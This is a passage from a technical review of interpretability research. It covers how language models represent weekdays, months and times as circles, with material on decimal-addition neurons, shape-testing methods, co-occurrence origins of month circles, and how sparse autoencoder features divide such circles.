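This transfer is the strongest evidence against addition on a twelve-month circle. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would share a position on such a circle, but copying them into an addition prompt gave different numbers. Even for month prompts that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of transfers gave the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

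The decimal sums also have circles. Feucht and colleagues trained decoding regressions on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for periods from 1 to 150. The fits were good for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which match the decimal system rather than the calendar. The regressions for periods 2, 5 and 10 again gave circles when applied to the calendar prompts without retraining.

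Moving a sum along these circles changed the answers in all the tasks. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June. This worked well on average, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied between prompts. The method largely failed for "three months after January", for instance. Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, acknowledges in its own account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the explanation is incomplete for this reason.

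The researchers also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that write to the directions containing the sum. Each neuron's activation repeats with one of the six decimal periods as the sum increases. The table gives the model's accuracy for steps of up to one cycle, and for plain sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons left in this MLP | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
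|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the calendar tasks. But the model still does far better than guessing without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

Weekdays fit the account least well, because Monday has no obvious number. In the transfers between tasks, the results made sense only if Monday was 5. In the steering experiment, treating Saturday as 0 worked best. Feucht and colleagues describe this as messy and don't claim to understand the numbering.

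The two numberings may be compatible, however. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, and 0 and 10 are the same point in each of these periods. The targets 0 to 6 are then equivalent to sums of 10 to 16, which stand for Saturday to Friday.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at the token that names the day, month or hour, and it persisted across the layers. Their result is consistent with the interventions on the starting day, because a model has to identify August before it can convert it to 8, and it could do so from August's position on a circle. But they dispute Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the calendar circles seem to be the format of the input and the output, with decimal addition in between.

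It is uncertain how far this applies to the original models, because Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, while Engels and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both original models. Shifting a digit by 5 on its circle often changed the number as expected. The original models therefore have suitable representations for decimal addition, but this doesn't show that they use them for weekdays or months.

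The late appearance of the answer circle is weaker evidence against the calendar circle than the transfers between tasks. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token before layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18. However, they searched only the first five principal components. In Mistral, the answer circle became clear only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the two inputs, so Feucht and colleagues could have missed a circle at layer 18.

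The errors give mixed evidence too. Llama 3.1 8B answered every month prompt correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. If the model used rotation, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. In the earlier experiment, however, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 month prompts with a sum above 12. Mistral missed 13 of those 78 and 6 of the other 66. The difficulty at the end of the year is large for Llama 3.1 8B, modest for Mistral and almost absent for Llama 3 8B, but the prompts and scoring also differed between experiments.

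Feucht and colleagues do not establish how the model converts 14 into February. They tested only counting forward, so counting back from July or finding the distance between two months may work differently.

The dispute also exposes a weakness of the periodic fit, which can give a high score for months to a unit with a period of ten, like some of the 28 neurons. Over the 24 hours of a day, such a unit's fit to a daily wave is at most about 0.10, similar to the average for noise. Over twelve months, its fit to a yearly wave is between 0.83 and 0.97, depending on the phase, because ten months are nearly a full year. Testing sums beyond 12 would distinguish a ten-month wave from a yearly one, because only the yearly wave has the same value at 3 and 15.

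## Testing the shape of many activations at once, and circles that come from word statistics

A periodic fit scores one unit at a time, so even a perfect score shows only one direction of a possible circle. Other methods score many activations together. Supervised multidimensional scaling compares candidate shapes, persistent homology tests for a loop without labels, and the Manifold Probe learns a curve from the data. A circle of months can pass all of these tests, but months also form a circle in simple models that only learn which words appear together and never calculate with time.

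### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, treat the search for a shape as a choice between stated alternatives. The researcher gives each text a label y between 0 and 1, such as a date's position in the year, and specifies how far apart any two labels should be. For a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius one:

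d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)),  with δ = |y₁ − y₂|

This puts 31 December next to 1 January. For a line, d is δ. For clusters, d is 0 when the labels are equal and 1 when they differ.

The method works out a set of target points with these distances, then fits a linear projection W from the activations to the targets. For a circle, the targets are (cos θ, sin θ), so this step is the decoding regression with an added penalty on large weights. What the method adds is a score that is comparable across shapes, the stress on held-out activations x:

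S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Both sums run over all pairs of texts. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

Their prompts describe three people, followed by a question about them. For example, each person takes a bus on a different date, and the model has to complete "The first person that took a bus was". For each task and model, they fitted the shapes to activations from about 500 prompts that the model answered correctly. The table gives some of the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the seasons task, the dates are the same but the question is who did something in a particular season, so there are only four labels.

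| Candidate shape | Dates | Seasons | Clock times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 0.72 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 | 1.21 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 | 0.89 |

For dates, the circle fit best in all seven models that Tiblias and colleagues tested on 500 resampled versions of the data. Its lead over the semicircle was consistent but often small. The semicircle puts 31 December and 1 January at opposite ends, so the distances across New Year test the circle more directly than the total stress does.

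The circle also came first for clock times in all seven models, but its scores of 1.13 to 1.40 indicate a poor fit. Placing every text at a random point on the unit circle would give an average stress of 0.38, which is a score of 0.97. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the date labels, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Coming first therefore shows only that the circle fit better than the other candidates. The researchers did find a clear circle at the last token of the time itself, but no well-organised one at the end of the prompt. They suggest that the two times in each prompt, the time of an event and the current time, may interfere with each other.

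The seasons column has the opposite problem, because every shape fits almost perfectly. If four averages don't lie in a common plane, a linear projection can move them to any four positions, on a circle or a line. Tiblias and colleagues make a similar point about a task with two labels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a projection can do the same with seven weekday averages or twelve month averages, even if the model represents each name by an unrelated direction. As with single units, testing on new sentences about the same seven days doesn't solve this, and neither does shuffling individual labels. A better test is to fit the projection on five days and check whether the other two land in the right places.

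To test whether the models use these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to them at the date or time token in the first layer. In three tasks chosen for high accuracy, noise in as few as two dimensions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace carries information the model needs, but noise would also lower accuracy if the model read the dates from it as separate categories. Even noise in all dimensions barely affected the clock-time task. The model splits 19:37 into several tokens and the noise reached only the minutes, but the hour is usually enough to answer the question.

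A well-formed circle did not guarantee correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the highest circle score for dates, 2.86, but only the instruction-tuned Llama models did better than chance across these tasks.

### Finding a loop from distances

Persistent homology finds loops in a cloud of points without labels or a candidate list. An edge joins any two points within a distance r of each other, and a filled triangle covers the space between any three points that are all within r of one another. As r grows from zero, a loop appears when edges close a ring around an empty region and disappears when triangles fill that region. The statistic is the range of r over which the loop lasts, since a loop that lasts over a wide range probably reflects the shape of the data and a brief one is probably noise.

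*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, a post about applying the method to language models, illustrates it with 20 points sampled from a circle of radius one. The loop appears at r = 0.85, when r is long enough to span the largest gap between neighbouring points, and disappears at 1.79. If the points were evenly spaced, the loop would appear at 0.31.

The method depends on a single gap, which makes it fragile for weekdays and months. The table gives exact values for averages on a circle of radius one.

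| Points | Loop appears | Loop disappears | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, evenly spaced | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.35 |
| The same without May | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Seven weekdays, evenly spaced | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| The same without one day | 1.56 | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Seven weekdays, half of the variance outside the circle's plane | 1.97 | 2.32 | 1.18 |
| Four corners of a square | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

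Removing one weekday cuts how long the loop lasts by almost two thirds. This could realistically happen with May, because "may" is also a common verb and its vector can end up out of place. In the fifth row, the circle is still perfect, but each day also has an equal amount of variation of its own in other dimensions. This makes all the distances more alike, so the loop disappears soon after it appears. Projecting onto the circle's plane would restore the loop, but the researcher would have to know the plane already. In the last row, four points in a rough square are enough to form a loop, which lasts longer in relative terms than the loop of six remaining weekdays.

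Using every token instead of one average per day gives more points, but the weekday cluster in GPT-2 is cone-shaped and has no lasting loop, since any ring on a cone's surface can slide to the tip and shrink to a point. Before testing for a loop, a researcher would have to drop the tokens with weak activations or rescale the points by activation strength.

The post applied the method to clusters of SAE features from GPT-2 and did not recover the weekday or month circles. It used one million tokens of text, reduced each cluster's points to 20 principal components, and computed a "ring score" that is high when one loop outlasts all others. One cluster had p-values of 0.005 and 0.045 on two versions of the score, but its features activated at the beginnings of texts, often on words starting with "E". The p-values came from comparing clusters with one another, so some clusters would look significant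 whatever the data. The post attributes the failure mainly to too few tokens and its choice of autoencoder, which is plausible, but the cone shape may also have contributed.

A clear loop in persistent homology does not show the order of the points along it. The result would be the same if Thursday sat between Monday and Tuesday. However, the method finds no loop among seven unrelated codes at equal distances from one another, because all the edges and triangles appear at once. It can therefore reject a case that supervised scaling might mistake for a circle.

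### Learning the curve from the data

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a probe that needs labels but no candidate shape. It assumes that an activation x is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the variable of interest z, such as the year, and one that depends on everything else in the text. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, for example cos θ. The Manifold Probe also learns the target, by choosing a function f together with the weights w and offset b to minimise the average of

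(f(z) − w·x − b)²

where f has mean zero and variance one, to rule out the trivial solution f = 0. After finding the most predictable function, the probe finds the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression estimates the direction in which the activations move as each function changes. Adding up these directions, each multiplied by its function, gives the curve that the activations follow as z varies.

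The statistic is the R² of each function on held-out texts. For a plain circle, the probe should find cos θ and sin θ, or rotated versions of them, with similar R² values, and the R² should drop sharply after these two. Unrelated codes for the seven weekdays would give six functions that are equally easy to predict.

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2-7b using the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, a variable that isn't cyclic. The most predictable function was almost the release year itself, but several others were also predictable. After Modell rotated the top five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. Modell then steered the model by adding points on the learned curve, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of a work's title. In early and middle layers, this shifted the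 model's answers towards the chosen year, which is evidence that the model uses the curve. Steering had no effect from about layer 20 of 32.

Modell estimates that the probe might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests reducing the activations with PCA first when fewer are available. More sentences about weekdays improve the estimates of the seven positions but don't add any positions between them, so calendar dates and clock times are better suited to learning a curve.

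Two choices in the fit could also produce a misleading circle. To avoid overfitting, the probe penalises functions that bend sharply. If a model had twelve unrelated codes for the months, every function of the month would be equally predictable, so the penalty would favour the smoothest ones. If the functions must also join up at the end of the year, the smoothest are the sine and cosine of the first harmonic, because the penalty on the second harmonic is 16 times as large. A plot of the first two functions would then show a perfect circle, and only the equally good scores of the later functions would reveal the problem. Functions with free ends give a fairer test, because December then meets January only if the activations place them together.

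The assumption that the variable is independent of the rest of the text is also doubtful when the variable is the month. Texts about December often mention Christmas, so a curve fitted to natural text would partly reflect how the model represents Christmas. Balanced prompts avoid this during the test, but they can't remove the association from the model's training data.

### A month circle without arithmetic

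Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how much that association can do. They took 10,000 common words and represented each passage of Wikipedia text as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, recording which of the words appeared. This is a "bag of words", because it discards word order. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list into far fewer numbers and rebuild it:

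f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here f is the list, and each column of W is the vector for one word. Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder has fewer internal dimensions than inputs, so the words have to share them. It is trained only to reconstruct which words were in the passage, with no questions about months.

With 1,000 internal numbers, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The same circle appeared when Prieto and colleagues applied PCA directly to the months in the data, without a trained network. January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than it does with August, and the vectors reflect this.

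Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between word vectors can help when words tend to appear together, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as interference to be kept small. If a passage mentions December, Christmas is more likely to appear too, so letting some of December's signal leak into Christmas improves the reconstruction. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to Christmas nearly cancel. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" therefore lie near the months they appear with.

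The circle depended on how strongly the network had to compress the data. As the number of internal dimensions grew, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared, but the Roman numerals from one to ten stayed in order. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features arranged in a cycle, the circle appeared only with fewer than six internal dimensions. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs. Weight decay also favoured arrangements that follow the correlations between words. A language model could therefore have a month circle partly because sharing dimensions saves space, whether or not it ever has to add months.

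### Why co-occurrence produces sines and cosines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their starting point is a table of associations between words, close to

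M = log( P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) )

which is positive when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that word embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table, used as a matrix, only multiplies by a constant, and the constant is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue.

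Four months are enough to show what happens. Suppose the association is 4 between a month and itself, 2 between months three months apart, and 1 between months six months apart:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| July | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| October | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted one place to the right, because the association depends only on the distance between months. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying the matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 4 − 1 = 3 for the January row, 2 − 2 = 0 for April, 1 − 4 = −3 for July and 2 − 2 = 0 for October. The result is three times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Its entries are the cosines of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The sines of the same angles, (0, 1, 0, −1), form another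 eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The first gives every month the same coordinate, so it vanishes when PCA subtracts the mean. The second completes two cycles per year. The two largest components that distinguish the months are therefore the cosine and the sine, and plotting one against the other puts January, April, July and October at equal intervals around a circle.

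The same holds for any number of months. Let c(k) be the association between months k steps apart. When the matrix multiplies a cosine wave with h cycles per year, the months k steps before and after a given month contribute equally, and

cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos x cos y

turns their sum into the original wave times a constant. Adding up all the distances gives the eigenvalue

λₕ = Σ c(k) cos(2πhk/12)

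where k runs over all twelve steps around the year. The circulant pattern guarantees waves, but not that the slowest wave comes first. For that, the association also has to fall off smoothly with distance, as Karkada and colleagues found in real text. If it halved with every additional month, the first harmonic would account for 44% of the variance between the twelve month vectors and the second harmonic for 22%.

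The average periodic fit of a random direction through such vectors would be roughly 0.4, compared with 0.18 for pure noise. Word statistics alone could therefore also put many more single units above a given threshold than noise would.

Removing the sentences that mention two months is a weak control, because Karkada and colleagues found that the circle survives it. They deleted all the associations between months from a table of 25,000 words based on Wikipedia, then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding May, still formed a circle in the right order. Their associations with seasonal words preserve this order, since words like "ski" are associated with December and words like "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to rebuild the order, but number words were not.

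The theory also explains why years can look circular although they don't repeat. When associations weaken with distance along a line, the leading eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends don't meet. Plotting two of these waves against each other can produce a nearly closed loop, which may be what Engels and colleagues saw for the years of the 20th century.

The predicted shapes closely matched those in both word embeddings and a large language model. The derivation covers only word embeddings, so word statistics explain why the months form a circle but not every change a language model makes to that circle. Language models can adjust a word's representation to its context. For instance, when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months became more circular from layer to layer.

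### Separating the circle's origin from its use

A month circle can be real, reproducible and in the right order without being evidence of a mechanism that computes with time. None of the three shape tests can rule out that the circle comes from word statistics, because such a circle has the shape they test for. Better data or a more accurate score would only make it more certain that the circle exists.

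The circles in modular addition can't come from co-occurrence statistics, because every pair of numbers is equally common in the training data. Prieto and colleagues call such circles "value-coding", since the network represents a quantity it needs for its task, and contrast them with circles that result from which words occur together. In their modular addition network, keeping only the directions of the relevant sines and cosines preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy to 3%. A language model's circle of months could have both causes at once.

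A circle may also reflect a variable other than the one the researcher labeled. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in three language models doing arithmetic. After finding a shape for a quantity such as the last digit of an answer, they removed the directions of related quantities, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shape again. By their criterion, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related quantity. Only 46 passed all their tests, including one for an effect on the output. A similar test for months would remove the directions for season and temperature and check whether the circle remains.

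Knowing where a shape came from isn't enough to tell whether a model uses it. Kumar and colleagues found that intervening on shapes inherited from related quantities changed the output about as often as intervening on the others. A model could likewise use a circle that came from word statistics, but only interventions like those on the weekday circles could show whether it does.

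## How SAE features divide a circle among themselves

Even when weekdays or months form a clear circle in a model's activations, a sparse autoencoder usually represents the circle with many features rather than one, and most of these features respond to only one part of it. Some researchers see the features as fragments of a shape that the autoencoder failed to keep together. Others think that the local features are the model's basic units and that the circle only summarises how they overlap.

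### A toy circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU autoencoders on points spread around a unit circle. They compared autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features. Each feature was active on one arc of the circle, and larger autoencoders divided the circle into smaller arcs. The extra features lowered the total loss slightly, and the loss levelled off only after dozens had been added.

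Most of the gain from finer division comes from reducing the sparsity penalty. Suppose four features point up, down, left and right. A point on one of these axes needs a total activation of about 1, but a point halfway between two axes needs both features at about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A feature pointing at that halfway point would bring the total back to 1. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the value that Michaud and colleagues used in a larger set of experiments, the average loss with four features is 0.122. Adding features cannot bring it below 0.0975, so finer division can reduce the loss by at most a fifth.

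This reduction in loss could come at the expense of rarer features. In Michaud and colleagues' model, a simple concept that is either present or absent has a loss of 1 without a feature and 0.1 with one. If 20 extra features achieved the whole possible reduction on the circle, each would lower the loss, on average, as much as a feature for a concept about 700 times rarer than the circle. A small autoencoder can lower its loss more by using those features for other concepts, but a very large one may not be able to. In one simulation, the most common item in the data was a shape whose loss kept falling slowly as it received more features, and every other item was a simple concept. An autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million different items.

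Other experiments in the same paper suggest that this may not happen in practice. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape ever more finely. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, or about four for a circle.

The encoder's offset is a likely reason. A ReLU feature can be limited to a narrow arc only if a negative offset cancels its response elsewhere, and the right offset depends on the distance from the centre. For example, a feature that is active within 15° of its preferred direction at a distance of 1 is active within 61° at a distance of 2 and never active at 0.5. TopK autoencoders could behave differently, because they keep only the largest activations, and which features have those depends mostly on the angle. The toy experiments, however, covered only ReLU and JumpReLU, which sets activations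 below a learned threshold to zero.

The weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is cone-shaped, so its points vary in distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument against runaway division, but they leave open whether real autoencoders suffer from it. They also looked for direct signs of runaway division in Gemma Scope, Google's set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Features that finely divide a low-dimensional shape should have nearly parallel decoder directions. Only 10 to 100 features in some of these autoencoders had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one autoencoder they inspected, those neighbours were never active.

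### Capture, tiling and dilution

The toy autoencoders had only the circle to represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) consider activations that are sums of several points, each on its own shape. For example, a text about a warm Tuesday might combine a point on a weekday circle with a point on a temperature curve. They ask how an autoencoder's features could represent one of these shapes.

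The tidiest possibility is subspace capture. An autoencoder captures a shape if a fixed set S of at most k features satisfies

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the shape. The sum runs over the features in S, fᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and k is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the shape. A circle has only one degree of freedom, the phase, but it lies in a plane, so k is 2.

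Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a shape if k of its directions span the right space, the reconstruction error is small, and no two directions are too similar. For a circle, the similarity must stay below 1/3. If an autoencoder divides the week into seven evenly spaced directions, one for each day, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.62, so the guarantee does not apply. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder and does not show whether training will find the right directions.

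Two features are usually too few for a real SAE, because activations can't be negative. Leaving aside the decoder's fixed offset, two features can rebuild at most three quarters of the variance of a circle centred on zero. Four can rebuild all of it, with two for each axis. If the circle's centre is away from zero because all weekday tokens share a general weekday component, three features that are always active can be enough, with activations that follow waves peaking 120° apart.

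When an autoencoder has more features than this available for a shape, different features can cover different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the features' regions barely overlap, so moving around the circle switches off one feature and switches on the next. In dilution, several features are active at every point and the active set changes gradually, but no small fixed set covers the whole shape.

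Engels and colleagues found three general and seven single-day features in a large GPT-2 autoencoder. These look like dilution, since a text about Tuesday activates features of both kinds.

These arrangements lead to very different periodic fits, even when they represent the same circle equally well:

| How features share the circle | Number of features | Active at each point | Periodic fit of each feature |
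|---|---|---|---|
| Always active, peaks 120° apart | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Each active on half of the circle | 4 | 2 | 0.84 |
| One feature per weekday | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Each active on a 60° arc | 24 | 4 | 0.30 |

The third row covers seven separate days, and the others cover a continuous circle. If the same features are active at every point and their directions are independent, each activation must be a constant plus a cosine and a sine of the phase, so the periodic fit is perfect. The fit gets worse as the features become more local. Ranking by periodic fit therefore favours captured circles over tiled ones.

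### Counting the features that a shape needs

Bhalla and colleagues use a score called restricted R² to tell capture from tiling. They first pick the decoder direction that accounts for the most variance in the shape, subtract what it accounts for, and repeat with the remainder. They then set the activations of all other features to zero, decode, and compute the share of the shape's variance that the reconstruction explains. A score close to 1 with only k features indicates capture.

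If seven features tile the circle so that each reconstructs one day perfectly and contributes nothing on the others, keeping n of them gives a restricted R² of n/7. Two features score 0.29, and a perfect score requires all seven.

The selection step is weak here because it uses only the decoder directions. Two directions two days apart on the circle account for 97.5% of the variance, but their features rebuild only two of the seven days. The selection step must then choose the other five features using the remaining 2.5%. In real activations, noise could easily outweigh this remainder and lead to the wrong choices. The score would then rise too slowly, and the shape would seem to need more features than it does.

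Bhalla and colleagues first tested the score on synthetic data. They used 48 shapes, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the shapes to the same average size and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these points and varied K, the number of features active at once, from 3 to 25.

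Capture was best at an intermediate K. When K was too low, unrelated shapes had to share features. When it was too high, many redundant features were active at each point and individual features became less specific.

The best K is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that restricted R² peaked near K = 4, but the groups of features that belonged to the same shape stood out most clearly between 8 and 16. Capturing four shapes at once takes about ten active features on average, which falls in the second range. Language models probably represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The benchmark is easier in this respect, because its 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total and would almost fit into the 128 available without sharing any.

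### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. These were the standard design with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active features across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains nested groups of features, so that the smaller groups also have to reconstruct the activations on their own). They trained the autoencoders, which had 32,768 or 65,536 features, on 500 million tokens of text and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

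The activations came from prompts made by filling short templates with values of variables such as weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. The 420 weekday prompts also varied the time of day, and the 199 year prompts had the form "The date is 1950".

As they kept more features, restricted R² rose, then levelled off at a number of features well beyond the dimension of each shape. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute these shapes. The published curve averages over all the shapes and autoencoders, so it doesn't give a separate count for the weekday circle. The weakness in the selection step could also have made the curve level off at a higher number of features. That weakness is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the activations of individual features are also evidence of dilution.

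For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three main dimensions of the weekday activations, ran them through each autoencoder, and coloured each point by its most active feature. Different features dominated around different days. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while those with a sparsity penalty divided it with straight boundaries. Such a map has separate regions even when all the features are active everywhere, because one of them is always the strongest. But three always-active features can produce at most three regions, so a separate region for each day suggests tiling.

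*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of this research for a wider audience, describes two features that respond at opposite ends of the temperature curve. One is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other is about extreme heat. Each label is reasonable, but neither refers to temperature as a scale.

Most of the autoencoders learned features for the last digit of the year, each active once every ten years, along with features that carried information about the decade. The last-digit features are periodic because the digit repeats, even though the years themselves don't. A search for one cycle over the whole range of years would miss them. Even with the correct period of ten years, a feature that responds to only one digit would have a periodic fit of only 2/9, or about 0.22.

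These features may have little to do with time. The Llama 3 models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the last token of "1994" is probably "4". Bhalla and colleagues read the activations at the last token, where a feature for the digit 4 would activate on every tenth number in any list of consecutive numbers. Prompts that spell out the year in words, or that continue for a few words after it, would help show whether the features encode time or only the last digit.

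They also compared different autoencoders. The decoder directions matched poorly, as did activations on random text, but activations on the points of a particular shape matched well. This suggests that different autoencoders keep the same shape even when they divide it among different features. It may also explain why steering with one feature often works badly. Raising a Tuesday feature pushes the model's activation outwards in one direction, but moving from Tuesday to Wednesday means lowering one feature while raising another. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the activation in small steps from one day's average position to the next day's, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly.

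### Finding features that belong together

If a circle is spread over many features, researchers need a way to find all of them. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with four others, all based on which features are active on the same tokens:

- conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active when the other is
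- the Pearson correlation between the sizes of the two activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features are active together with how often this would happen by chance
- the couplings of an Ising model, a model that physicists developed for magnets.

The Ising model ignores the size of the activations. It sets sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

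exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j once all the others are taken into account. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if there is no direct link. For example, features for "Monday" and "January" may often be active together only because both occur in dates. If the dictionary also has a feature for dates, its couplings to "Monday" and "January" can account for this, leaving the coupling between those two close to zero.

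The signs of the couplings also indicate how the features share a shape. Captured shapes should have positive couplings, because the same features are always active together. Shattered shapes should have negative ones, because when one feature is active the others are not. Diluted shapes should have both. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group. The ten weekday features in GPT-2 have 45 pairs. The 24 pairs that include a general weekday feature should be positive and the 21 pairs of single-day features should be negative. The average would then be 3/45, or about 0.07, which is typical of dilution.

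Decoder similarity can fail in either case. The directions that capture a plane may be at right angles, with a similarity of zero, and the directions for opposite sides of a tiled circle have a strongly negative similarity. Pearson correlation can also fail. Two overlapping features are often active together, which makes their correlation more positive, but where they overlap, one activation falls as the other rises, which can cancel this effect.

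In the comparison, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the shapes more clearly than decoder similarity and Pearson correlation did. The test was very small, with the top three features for each of three variables (colours, weekdays and temperature), so only nine pairs of features came from the same variable. It may also have been biased against decoder similarity. If the top three features came from the selection procedure used for restricted R², each new direction was chosen to capture what the previous ones had missed, which favours directions that are far apart. Decoder similarity did find the weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral, so it can work when an autoencoder has enough features around a circle for neighbours to be similar.

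The Ising model is also hard to fit, because an autoencoder with 32,768 features has over 500 million pairs and most features are rarely active. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in a thousand, both should be active on only about one token in a million. Never seeing them active together in a sample of a million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that they exclude each other. Detecting a fully shattered circle requires far more text, or prompts in which its features are often active.

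When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole BatchTopK autoencoder, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also recovered a group they had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. They do not list weekdays among the recovered groups. They regard grouping features after training as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the signal. They recommend developing autoencoders that treat whole shapes as units.

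### The case for single features as basic units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption, that each activation is a sum of a few "atoms" chosen from a very large but fixed set. Each atom has one direction and a non-negative strength, like an SAE feature. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder that allows the right number of active features recovers the most common atoms first, and that larger autoencoders keep these and add rarer ones.

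They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the decoder directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. The directions were therefore more stable across autoencoder sizes than feature splitting would suggest.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting as a passing stage as dictionaries grow. A small autoencoder might have one feature for pets. A larger one might have a "pet and dog" feature and a "pet and cat" feature, but no general one. In a still larger one, "pet", "dog" and "cat" each get their own feature. They found this pattern in features for words beginning with "a", where the general feature got worse and then recovered as the dictionary grew. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use more features at once, so a shortage of active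 features may have caused it. The weekday features in GPT-2 fit this account, since the smallest autoencoder has one general feature and the largest has both general and single-day features.

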